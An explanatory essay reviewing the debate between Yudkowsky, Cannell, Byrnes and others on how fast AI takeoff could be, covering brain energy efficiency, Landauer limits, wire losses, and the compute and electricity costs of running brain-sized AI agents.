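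Since 2024, the leading language models have recovered some of the serial depth by writing out long chains of reasoning before answering, where each word depends on the words before it. This helps with hard problems, which fits Yudkowsky's argument. But it doesn't reduce the computation that thinking takes, because every word still requires a full pass through a large parallel network.

Yudkowsky expects raw speed to play a modest role in takeoff and better algorithms to matter more. He remarks that humans dominate the planet without having the fastest neurons of any species.

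### Flaws a machine might not share

Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, even though, by Yudkowsky's crude estimate, their brains perform 1e16 operations a second. He takes failures like this as a sign that human reasoning is far from the best possible design.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to civilisation. Seven billion brains, each with 1e11 neurons and 1,000 synapses per neuron firing 100 times a second, perform about 1e26 operations a second. But most people are not scientists, and scientists sleep, spend years in school and can share ideas only through speech and writing. He gives the example of a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example. He suspects that the computing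 power humanity effectively applies to a problem such as AI research is small enough for a well-funded project to buy. An AI could then overtake the whole field without new hardware.

Cannell answers that AI trained on human writing picks up human biases, and that biases have not kept good programmers from getting nearly all the performance their machines can deliver. This is a reasonable reply about errors of judgement, but it doesn't apply to sleep, schooling and slow communication, which come from having a biological brain and which an AI does not inherit from text.

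*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes a different objection. Intelligence helps most when there are many possible ideas and little evidence about which will work, but the same uncertainty limits how well even a very intelligent agent can choose among them. The paper gives each agent a score β, where 1 means perfect foresight about untested ideas, and caps the smarter agent's advantage at the ratio of the two scores. If human researchers scored 0.05, no AI could do more than 20 times better. Slow physical experiments would reduce the advantage further. The paper treats software as a partial exception because testing there is quick, so the objection is weaker for a takeoff driven mainly by software.

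Yudkowsky has also pointed to AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell objects that it used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than a human expert could in a lifetime, and that Go is simple enough for a tiny network to learn. His *Brain Efficiency* gave a much lower estimate of the games played, about as many as a professional plays in ten years. By either estimate, AlphaZero did not learn more per game than people do. A commenter doubted that Go's simplicity explains the result, since AI also beat people at Dota 2, a video game much more complicated than Go.

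For takeoff speed, though, how long an AI takes to learn matters more than how many games it needs. An AI that learns inefficiently can still surpass people quickly if it can practise fast enough. Fast practice is possible in mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check the answers, but not in drug trials.

### Recalcitrance and the role of software

Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff depends on how far, and how easily, an AI could improve on the algorithms of brains and present AI, so dropping the energy claim would leave it largely unaffected. By 2013 he no longer expected faster chips to play much part, because an AI would prefer improvements it could make immediately. Cannell uses his convergence argument to deny that there is much to gain from better algorithms.

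In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the dependence as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard further improvement is. If the AI does its own research, optimisation power may grow in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth is only linear. Recalcitrance has to rise steeply as a system approaches its limits, which is how headroom affects speed. But a distant limit doesn't guarantee low recalcitrance, since improvements could exist but be very hard to find.

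Bostrom expected plenty of room because digital minds have many possible advantages. In hardware, he lists faster components and internal communication, more components, more memory, and greater reliability. In software, people can edit and copy a digital mind, its copies can share goals and memories, and designers can add modules for new kinds of task. Only some of these are gains in efficiency. For example, a machine with ten times as many components may not use each one more efficiently.

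He thought takeoff could be fast, which for him meant minutes to days, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). For example, AI might be held back by a single missing insight that is found only after everything else is in place. Recalcitrance would then be high before the discovery and very low just after it.

### What smooth progress counts against

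Language models have instead improved fairly predictably as companies spent more on computation. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that most technologies develop incrementally and that Yudkowsky did not anticipate language models. Cannell argues that every year of smooth progress makes it less likely that there is an undiscovered design many OOMs better.

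In 2021, Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's forecast, arguing that such estimates err on the late side because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the forecast's assumptions held up in most cases where contemporaries challenged them, but that its central date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, though the models that made the date look too late came from the kind of scaling that Cotra described.

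His theory allows for smooth progress before takeoff. Just as a reactor with k slightly below 1 seems under control, an AI that cannot yet improve itself advances only as fast as its human developers can improve it. He expected only a narrow border between this condition and self-sustaining improvement. AI systems have helped engineers write AI software for several years without taking off, so the border seems to be wider than he suggested. It is still unclear how fast progress would be once AI needed no human help.

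### Byrnes and the undiscovered algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, predicts a fast takeoff, and his prediction doesn't assume that the brain is wasteful or that AI will improve itself. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and that the brain uses a far better one, which nobody has yet worked out.

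Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run roughly the same learning algorithm, starting from random connections. The brain's design fits in a small genome, yet people with that design invented farming, science and rockets. He argues that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, so existing human knowledge naturally limits them. Children can go beyond imitation. Those who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

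Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AI could match a person's ability and speed on something like one consumer gaming GPU, and could be trained on the same hardware. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computation developers were using for language models in 2022. If we compare it with GPT-4, which finished training that year and used 1e25 FLOP by Cannell's figure, the brain-like AI would need 1e22. This is at the bottom of the range for a human lifetime and about 300,000 times less than the 3e27 FLOP extrapolated for a frontier model in late 2026. Eight H100s at their peak rate could do it in two weeks, about as long as Byrnes expects training to take once developers have spread it over several chips.

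On these figures, existing chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level minds. The memory requirement is the weakest part of the estimate. Cannell put the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes, hundreds of times what a gaming GPU holds. If human-level ability needs anything close to that, Byrnes's estimate is off by two or three orders of magnitude.

Byrnes thinks it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years, to get from the first impressive brain-like AI to superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, the same step takes millions of person-years of research. In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be so low that a few human researchers would be enough. He thinks Yudkowsky puts too much emphasis on AI doing AI research, because an AI that was good enough at research would already be good at everything else.

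Takeoff could be fast even if Cannell is right that the brain is near the limits, because AI software could still jump several orders of magnitude to reach the brain's level. Byrnes mentions more neurons, more speed, better motivation and direct communication between copies as ways to go beyond that level, though several of these would take extra hardware.

One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that a simple core does not imply quick progress. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but developing them still took many years of research. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes answers that the long series of improvements came from language models' reliance on data and computation, which brain-like AI would not share. Another commenter quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets, which would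 make the remaining jump smaller.

Others ask why nobody has found such a valuable algorithm already. Byrnes grants that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, but points out that some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, took a long time to find. Researchers were also confused for decades about causal inference, the problem of telling causes from correlations, before the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed a simple framework.

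As of 2026, language models have solved open problems in mathematics. This weakens one part of Byrnes's premise, because it shows that they can go beyond existing human knowledge, at least in a subject where computers can check the work. Byrnes's test for human-level AI is different. The AI must found a company and build it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help, and he expects language models never to pass. Success in mathematics also doesn't affect his claim about efficiency. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) lists learning from limited data as an open problem for language models, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that they use very roughly 100,000 times more computation to learn than people do. A much better algorithm could therefore exist even if there is no limit to what language models can do.

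Language models have become more likely to help find the new algorithm. Byrnes expected them to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to programming software, which now looks like an underestimate. The more capable language models become before the algorithm is found, the smaller the lead it would give its discoverers, because their rivals would already have powerful AI. The gain in efficiency could still be sudden. If Byrnes is right about training, a company with a million GPUs could retrain its AI with the new algorithm in a couple of weeks.

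## The case that takeoff does not depend on efficiency beyond the brain

Several of Cannell's critics grant that the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency but doubt that this matters much. An AI company can give a machine more power and space than a brain has and run as many copies as it can pay for, even if the machine is no more efficient than the brain on any measure.

### More power and more space

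Birds are very efficient in distance flown per calorie. In a comment on *Brain Efficiency*, a user named Vaniver pointed out that planes succeeded without matching that efficiency. Jet fuel is so much easier to get than bird food that a less efficient plane can be cheaper to run, and no bird can fly from New York to London as fast. Vaniver thinks aviation had a fast takeoff in the technical sense, although reasoning like Cannell's would have predicted a long struggle to match birds' efficiency.

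Brains evolved when calories were scarce and cooling was difficult. Vaniver's GPU, by contrast, drew 200 watts and released the heat into the room at almost no cost. Adding a second GPU to a computer is also only slightly inconvenient, whereas a body cannot take a second brain.

Cannell accepts much of this. He has said that jets and computer chips outperform biology because engineers can use rare materials and high-energy processes that a self-reproducing organism cannot, and that the main benefit is much higher energy density. He and his critics disagree about how much more capable extra power can make an AI, and how soon.

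Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where most of this debate took place, took the argument about size furthest. Commenting on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he wrote that a superintelligence could just build a brain the size of a factory. He thought 10 to 30 OOMs of improvement were available without packing computation more densely, and gave the output of a single power plant as an example. That range is too high for one plant, since a gigawatt is 50 million times the brain's 20 watts, or 7.7 OOMs, but this is still more than the six OOMs of headroom in Cannell's original argument.

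Byrnes expects AI to match some of the brain's abilities long before it matches the brain's efficiency. He argues that ability could then rise quickly through better code, more or better training, or more chips. He leaves out better chips because he considers that route too slow.

### Copies and exceptional people

The last footnote of *Brain Efficiency* lists more advantages that Cannell concedes to AI. Besides copying themselves and running faster, digital minds could share modules, enlarge a module beyond what fits in a brain, and connect directly to other computers.

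Each person needs decades to become an expert, but a trained AI can be copied. The company pays for training once, and each further copy costs only what it takes to run. Copies can also learn from far more experience than one person could live through. GPT-4 took in many lifetimes of data in about three months, which Cannell estimates was roughly 10,000 times faster than a person could have. Parallel training made up for its inefficient learning.

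A million copies of one expert would be less useful than a million different experts, because human groups gain a lot from specialisation. Some copies would have to retrain for other work, but the company would need to train only one specialist in each new field and could then copy it. Pooling what the copies learn on the job is harder, because someone has to find a way to merge it into one network without damaging what the network has already learned.

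The copies could also be of an exceptional mind like von Neumann's. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* argued that humans are just the first species clever enough to build a technological civilisation, so human ability is little evidence of how far intelligence can go. Cannell agreed, but denied that even von Neumann was orders of magnitude more productive than other people on the same energy budget. The argument about copies still works if the difference is smaller. If an AI as good as the best human researcher uses no more energy than one as good as an average researcher, a company can fill a data centre with copies of the better one, whereas a university can hire only the few such people who exist.

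### What a brain-sized agent would cost

Cannell estimates that a brain-sized agent running on GPUs would use 1 kilowatt. That is 8,766 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $900 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell's own figure, which includes cooling, was $2,000. A gigawatt would run a million such agents. He expects brain-like chips to eventually reduce the power to 10 watts per agent. A gigawatt would then run 100 million agents, each using about $9 of electricity a year.

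The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, considered $2,000 a year negligible for a human-level agent. A full-time worker on the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour earns about $15,000 a year. Byrnes argued that even a machine using 1,000 times the brain's power would cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage. His arithmetic is right, since 20 kilowatts costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A machine can be this inefficient because the brain uses so little energy. At the same price, its 20 watts would cost $18 a year.

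The chips cost much more than the electricity. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the Colossus campus in Memphis has 670,000 AI chips, 1.29 gigawatts of computing equipment and a capital cost of $48.7 billion. That is about $38,000 per kilowatt, or $7,500 per kilowatt each year if the equipment lasts five years. Electricity brings the annual total to $8,400, before cooling, staff and interest. The table applies these prices to agents that use different amounts of power.

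| Power per agent | Multiple of the brain's power | Electricity per year | Electricity and chips per year | Electricity and chips per hour | Agents per gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 W | 0.5 | $9 | unknown, as no such chip exists | unknown | 100 million |
| 1 kW | 50 | $900 | $8,400 | $1 | 1 million |
| 20 kW | 1,000 | $18,000 | $170,000 | $19 | 50,000 |
| 200 kW | 10,000 | $180,000 | $1.7 million | $190 | 5,000 |

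With chips included, Byrnes's 20-kilowatt machine costs well over the minimum wage but is still cheap for skilled work. A researcher who costs $300,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $150 an hour. An AI of equal ability would therefore lose its cost advantage when it used somewhat less than 10,000 times the brain's power. Cannell named 10,000 as a level of inefficiency at which AI could not compete with people. He and Kokotajlo agreed that a factor of 100 or 1,000 would not stop human-level AI and that a factor of a billion would.

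All of this depends on Cannell's estimate of 1 kilowatt, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. At 10 kilowatts, an agent would cost about $10 an hour.

The largest data centres are now about the size of the one in the example. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first, with about 1,037 megawatts. A month later, TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍* gave 1,246 megawatts for Colossus 2, the newer part of the Memphis complex, and reported Elon Musk's statement that this would double in about 30 days. On Cannell's figures, Colossus 2 could run 1.2 million brain-sized agents day and night.

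### Rent, energy and construction

Cannell answered that electricity is only part of the cost of running AI. In 2022 he estimated that renting hardware for one agent cost about $5,000 a year for consumer GPUs and at least $20,000 for data-centre GPUs. He concluded that AI would have little or no cost advantage in low-paid robotic work and perhaps a tenfold advantage in programming and research.

The $8,400 from the Colossus figures falls between his two prices, so his estimate has held up fairly well. But it gives little reason to think energy efficiency is important. If electricity is about 10% of the cost, a chip that did the same work with no electricity would make an agent only about 10% cheaper. Kokotajlo's guess that energy was less than a tenth of the cost of computing was about right.

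Cannell also predicted that human-level AI would make GPU prices rise sharply until factories could meet demand. Kokotajlo replied that the price of uranium probably rose when nuclear weapons were invented, and asked why that mattered. Higher prices would hurt companies that rent their chips by the hour, but would not reduce the number of agents that the world's existing chips could run.

Cannell expects energy's share of the cost to grow because chips will stay in use longer once new ones are barely better. On the Colossus figures, electricity would rise from 10% of the total to 19% if the equipment lasted ten years and to 32% if it lasted twenty. But the total would fall from $8,400 per kilowatt to about $4,700 or $2,800, respectively. Because the total would fall so much, energy's growing share is a weak reason to expect a slow takeoff.

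His point about supply is stronger. In 2023 he told Habryka that a gigawatt data centre would hold about a million GPUs and probably cost over $100 billion. He added that Nvidia would have to grow about tenfold to supply it. Around the same time, he doubted that developers could scale training to 1e27 FLOP, a hundred times his figure for GPT-4, any time soon.

The industry grew faster than he expected, and Colossus passed a gigawatt for about half the price he expected. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) found that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month, so a run a hundred times larger would have taken a little over four months. A sister site in Wisconsin should manage more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the larger run to under two weeks.

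A takeoff lasting a few weeks would have to run almost entirely on chips that were already installed. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At the faster rate, capacity grows by 10% in a month and 80% in half a year. One site can double in a month, as Musk promised for Colossus 2, but only because its owner ordered the chips and started construction long before.

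The power supply could grow a great deal over several years. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas-fired generation that developers plan to build specifically for data centres. If they built all of it and ran it at full capacity, it could power 177 million agents at 1 kilowatt each. Filling those data centres at Colossus prices would cost about $6.7 trillion. This fits Byrnes's view that making more chips is far harder than making the electricity to run them.

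### A takeoff with no room for improvement

In a 2023 exchange, Cannell asked Kokotajlo whether Yudkowsky's fast takeoff could still happen if hardware had stopped improving, training a human-level AI took at least 1e24 FLOP, and no significant room remained for better hardware or software.

Kokotajlo answered that he thought the assumptions were approximately correct, but that he still expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI in weeks rather than years. By superintelligence he meant AI significantly better than the best humans ever at all relevant intellectual tasks. He thought that without much room for efficiency above the brain, AI would reach a lower ceiling than Yudkowsky imagined and probably improve a bit more slowly on the way there.

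He accepted the premise about software only in a narrow sense, though. He was willing to assume that AI could not improve on the brain by the measures in Cannell's list, such as operations per joule and the amount of data needed to learn. He did not extend that assumption to how good AI could get at research for a given amount of money or computation, and he expected a takeoff driven mostly by software. He compared Cannell to a bird enthusiast in 1900 declaring that planes would never outcompete pigeons. His answer therefore doesn't show that a fast takeoff could happen if AI had no room at all to become more efficient than the brain.

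If the premise is strict, no discovery can ever get more ability out of the same computation, so AI researchers could no longer speed up AI progress by improving the software. The company could still move chips from serving customers to running more agents, or train a larger successor for longer. How quickly it could train the successor depends on how much computation the first human-level AI took to train. If that was only 1e24 FLOP, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could train three of Cannell's tenfold levels in about eight days. If it was 3e27 FLOP, the next level alone would take seven months. More computation alone could produce a takeoff within Kokotajlo's timescale of weeks in the first case but not in the second, which is closer to the systems that companies are building now.

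Cannell partly agreed with Kokotajlo, depending on what counts as superintelligence. He expected the most competitive training runs to keep taking a few months or more, which would make takeoff fairly slow. He also thought that very expensive minds of roughly human ability might soon run 100 or 1,000 times faster than people. They would finish urgent work sooner, but he didn't think they would do more work in total than ordinary copies using the same computing power.

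Once every available chip was in use, a takeoff of this kind could grow only as fast as factories made more chips, and the power supply would eventually limit it too. Cannell put the world's power production at under 5 terawatts, enough for 250 million agents at 20 kilowatts each or 5 billion at 1 kilowatt. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* inferred that a takeoff would stall at around a billion brain-equivalents, about the scale of human civilisation but much better coordinated, until the AI could add more power. Another replied that this was like describing early humans as elephants with better coordination, and that people would have lost control long before the stall.

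AI that stalled at the brain's efficiency would still be far beyond any human organisation, so superhuman AI does not require greater efficiency than the brain's. How quickly AI would reach that point is less certain. The stock of chips hardly changes over a few weeks, so most of any rapid gain would have to come from software that gets more out of them. Habryka told Cannell that the bottlenecks were better algorithms and the production of GPUs. Cannell came to agree that, unless an AI could easily build far better hardware with nanotechnology, a fast takeoff depended mainly on how much room for improvement remained in software and in the scaling laws.

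## How far the brain is from the physical limits of computing

Cannell estimates that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the energy limits for a conventional computer of its size. Yudkowsky estimates that it is almost six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Both start from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature.

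### The least heat that erasing a bit can release

A memory bit has two possible physical states, 0 and 1. Erasing it sets it to one of them, say 0, whatever state it was in before. Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of states a system could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin. W is 2 before the erasure and 1 afterwards, so the bit loses k ln 2 of entropy.

Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses. Adding entropy S to surroundings at temperature T requires at least T × S of heat. Erasing one bit therefore releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature (300 kelvin), that is 2.9e-21 joules, or about 0.018 electronvolts (eV). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in moving through a potential difference of one volt, 1.6e-19 joules.

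Nobody tested the limit for about fifty years. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, tested it with a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide, floating in water. A camera tracked the particle, and a computer applied voltages that pushed it as if it sat in a landscape with two valleys. The left valley stood for 0 and the right for 1. To erase the bit, the computer lowered the barrier between the valleys, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the barrier again and removed the tilt. The particle ended up in the right valley wherever it had started.

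Slower erasures took less work. The physicists extrapolated to an infinitely slow erasure and got 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with the predicted kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT. They then repeated the cycle without the tilt, so the particle could end up in either valley and no information was lost. The work fell to 0.05 kT. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, also found that the heat levels off at the Landauer limit when the erasure is slow.

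This limit caps the brain at about 1e22 erasures a second. Kaplan thinks the true number is far lower, according to the notes of his conversation with Open Philanthropy. He expects most of the brain's computation to be visible in the signals that pass between neurons. Getting near 1e22 would take a huge amount of extra computing hidden inside each neuron. He finds that implausible, partly because neurons are much alike in all species, including simple ones with very few neurons. Neurons also waste energy by making their signals large enough to stand out from noise and by relying on diffusion.

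In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, accepts the bound as a first pass but expects it to be a large overestimate. He reasons that a neuron needs complicated machinery to send a single bit down its axon, the fibre that carries its output. Wolpert helped to show that ribosomes, which build proteins, come within about two orders of magnitude of the limit. He expects neurons to be much less efficient than that, though he says he doesn't know.

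The physicist Jess Riedel adds, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), that most of what happens in a brain, such as cell maintenance, produces entropy without computing anything. He also says that nerves whose function we understand, like those that make a leg kick, use far more energy than the limit requires for the few bits they send.

A count of synapses supports all three. If the brain performs 1e14 synaptic operations a second and each erases 16 bits, it erases 1.6e15 bits a second, which is between six and seven orders of magnitude below the Landauer bound.

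### Why one camp gets two orders of magnitude and the other gets six

Cannell multiplies about 2e14 synapses by 0.5 operations per synapse per second to get 1e14 operations per second. Dividing his 10 watts by this rate gives 1e-13 joules, or about 620,000 eV, per operation. The two camps can agree on this figure and still disagree about the minimum energy the operation requires.

*Brain Efficiency* treats each synaptic operation as an analog multiplication with about 8 bits of precision. An analog device represents a number as a physical quantity, such as the number of ions that cross a membrane. Random variation in a count of N particles is about √N, so distinguishing the 256 levels of an 8-bit number takes about 256², or 65,536, particles. At 0.1 eV per particle, the multiplication uses at least about 6,000 eV.

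Cannell's main critic on this point is DaemonicSigil, a LessWrong user who wrote *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. DaemonicSigil assumes a digital multiplication instead. Two 8-bit numbers have 16 bits in total, and erasing all 16 at about 0.02 eV each takes 0.32 eV.

| Least energy for one operation | Gap if the brain does 1e14 operations a second | Gap if it does 1e15 |
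| --- | --- | --- |
| 6,000 eV (Cannell, analog) | 2.0 OOMs | 1.0 OOM |
| 0.32 eV (DaemonicSigil, digital) | 6.3 OOMs | 5.3 OOMs |

The two minimums differ by 4.3 orders of magnitude. About 3.6 of these come from counting 65,536 particles instead of 16 bits, and the other 0.7 comes from assuming 0.1 eV for each instead of 0.02 eV. So the choice between analog and digital matters much more here than the energy assumed per bit.

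The number of operations is also uncertain. Across Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses each second, either gap could be an order of magnitude larger or smaller. Cannell leans towards the high end, which is partly why his gap is about one.

### What a reliable bit costs

Heat can flip a bit by accident, so a bit needs an energy barrier between its two states. The chance of a flip falls exponentially as the barrier gets higher. On Cannell's figures, the error rate is 49% with a barrier of 0.02 eV and about 1% with a barrier of 0.1 eV, and errors become very rare at 1 eV. Cannell calculates that a GPU built from the smallest possible transistors and running at about 1 eV would make a couple of errors a month.

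Conventional chips turn all of a bit's energy into heat when they erase it. If a reliable bit needs 1 eV, erasing it releases more than 50 times the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. Cannell therefore regards that limit as applying only to erasures that are infinitely slow or fail half the time.

DaemonicSigil replies that the energy holding a bit in place is different from the energy lost in erasing it. A machine could lower the barrier, move the bit, raise the barrier and get back most of the energy it put in. In the comments on a follow-up post, *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, the two argued over a simulated procedure of this sort, which raises the energy of the unwanted state slowly so that the particle can leave before much energy has gone into lifting it.

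Cannell objected that DaemonicSigil had calculated the average energy over many erasures, whereas a computer has to erase a particular bit at a particular time. DaemonicSigil replied that only the energy varied between runs, while the chance of success approached 100% in every run. Cannell also argued that reliably lowering a barrier amounts to moving another bit, which then has to be erased too. DaemonicSigil replied that the barrier moves the same way in every cycle, whatever the bit was, so its motion contains no information to erase.

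The particle experiment supports DaemonicSigil. Its barrier was 13 kT high, which made accidental crossings rare, but a slow erasure took only 0.71 kT. If the barrier's height determined the energy needed, the physicists should have measured about 13 kT. However, 13 kT is only a third of the roughly 40 kT in 1 eV, and the experiment was extremely slow. The particle took about 15 seconds to drift from one valley to the other, and the physicists' fitted curve gives about 2 kT for an erasure lasting that long. The physicists also counted only the work done on the particle, not the energy used by the camera, laser and computer.

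*Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) explains how each side can be right about a different kind of machine. It analyses erasing information with control signals that look the same when run backwards in time, like the regular clock pulses in today's computers. With these signals, the minimum energy needed far exceeds Landauer's limit and grows without bound as the error rate approaches zero. The paper concludes that efficient and accurate computing needs control signals without this symmetry.

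Both sides had cited Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, who later joined the comments. He explained that his figure of 1 eV was for conventional designs, which throw away the signal's energy. More complicated procedures could get closer to kT ln 2, generally by taking longer. He warned that most analyses of these procedures leave out the energy needed to run the controls, which can be substantial.

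DaemonicSigil is right about thermodynamics and Cannell about the chips that companies make. Cannell's factor of 50 is 1.7 orders of magnitude, so it could not close a gap of six orders of magnitude by itself.

### Whether the multiplication has to be analog

DaemonicSigil points out that physics doesn't require a machine to multiply the way a synapse does. DaemonicSigil adds that if the brain needs the randomness of analog signals, a machine could get that randomness from the surrounding heat, which in principle saves energy.

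Cannell's simple model of a synapse predicts that about 100,000 charged particles take part in each operation, which matches estimates of how many ions cross the receiving cell's membrane when a signal arrives. This match is evidence that the model describes real synapses, but it doesn't show how little energy another device could use for the same job.

The figure also depends heavily on precision, because each extra bit quadruples the number of particles. Cannell chose 8 bits partly because artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn well. He also cites measurements showing an average precision of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. If every operation needed only 5 bits, the minimum would be about 1,000 particles and 100 eV, and the brain would be 3.8 orders of magnitude away from it instead of two. Cannell answers that synapses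 vary in precision and that the most precise ones use most of the energy. This is a fair point, but it makes the result depend on how many synapses reach 8 bits.

Cannell's better argument is that a conventional digital multiplier would not use much less energy. DaemonicSigil's 0.32 eV covers only the two input numbers, but nearly every logic gate in an ordinary multiplier also discards information. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one. A textbook 8-bit multiplier has roughly 300 gates, so at 1 eV per gate it would use about 300 eV before counting any wires. The brain's 620,000 eV is 3.3 orders of magnitude above that. Cannell also counts the transistors and every small segment of wire between them, and concludes that digital and analog multipliers use about the same energy at 8 bits.

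A multiplier could get down to 0.32 eV only by doing its internal steps reversibly, so that it discards no information along the way. The thermodynamic gap of six orders of magnitude is therefore real, but no ordinary digital chip could close it. For conventional machines, much of the remaining disagreement is about how much energy the wires must use.

### Whether wires must lose energy

Sending a bit from one place to another requires no minimum amount of energy. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a full hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell accepts this for light signals and superconductors but considers both impractical for the short connections inside a chip. His claim is about ordinary wires and axons, which lose energy as they carry a signal.

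Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about 1 nanometre long, which is roughly the wavelength of an electron with 1 eV of energy. The signal moves one tile at a time, and each step uses up the energy of a whole bit. At 1 eV per nanometre, this comes to about 100 femtojoules (1 fJ is 1e-15 joules) per bit per millimetre, or 10 fJ with weaker signals and error correction. Wires on real chips fall in the same range, which Cannell takes as strong support for his model. He applies it to about a billion metres of axons and dendrites (the branches that receive a neuron's inputs), carrying 10 bits a second on average, and gets a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for the brain's wiring.

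Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, rejected the model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. In the model, two neighbouring tiles that each hold a bit could be in any of four states: 00, 01, 10 or 11. Once the second tile copies the first, only 00 and 11 are possible. Half the states have disappeared, so the Landauer limit applies. In a real wire, by contrast, neighbouring parts never hold different bits, so no states disappear. Byrnes gives the example of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. The signal crosses the wire in far less time than that, so the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire.

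In standard circuit theory, charging and discharging a chip's wires uses energy in proportion to the square of the voltage. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but Byrnes estimates that a signal of 0.7 millivolts would be enough to stand out from the noise in a wire. Designers use the same voltage for both because it is much simpler. By his estimate, the wires therefore run at about 700 times the voltage the signal needs and use about 500,000 times the energy.

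Byrnes's formula also gives about 11 fJ per bit per millimetre for a typical chip wire. It predicts the observed losses as well as Cannell's tile model does, so the match with real chips is no reason to prefer the tile model. Byrnes thinks several ways of lowering the voltage are physically sound, but he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

Another LessWrong user, spxtr, tested the claimed bound against a cable that anyone can buy. The calculation goes as follows:

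- Put 1 watt of signal at 5 gigahertz into 100 metres of a particular rigid coaxial cable. By the manufacturer's figures, about 0.9 watts turns into heat on the way.
- The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most information a channel can carry as B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the range of frequencies, S the power received and N the noise power. With only thermal noise, this cable could carry about 160 billion bits a second.
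- Dividing the lost power by the bit rate and by the length gives about 0.05 fJ per bit per millimetre.

That is 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure of 10 fJ. Adding ten or a hundred times more noise raises the result only to about 0.07 fJ. The calculation assumes ideal encoding, which no real equipment quite achieves, but equipment could fall well short of the ideal and still use less than 10 fJ.

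Cannell replied to Byrnes that he regretted calling his limit "fundamental". He now described it as a trade-off between energy and space, in which wires can waste less energy if they are thicker or slower. One low-loss coaxial cable, for example, is centimetres thick, but a chip needs billions of connections. He suggested that carbon nanotubes might cut the loss per nanometre by three orders of magnitude but would be much slower than copper. He added that thin axons lose about as much energy per bit as his tiles, and that axons with an insulating sheath do about as well as the copper wires on chips. He argued that evolution and engineers had reached the same trade-off with different materials, so it is probably hard to beat.

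A commenter on Byrnes's post traced the tiles to papers by the engineers Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov. The papers describe an imaginary chip with its switches packed as tightly as possible, in which each switch has to copy its output to about four others. The energy per tile comes from that copying. For long wires, Cavin and Zhirnov use the same formula as Byrnes. If this reading is right, Cannell took the energy used where a signal branches and applied it to the whole length of the wire.

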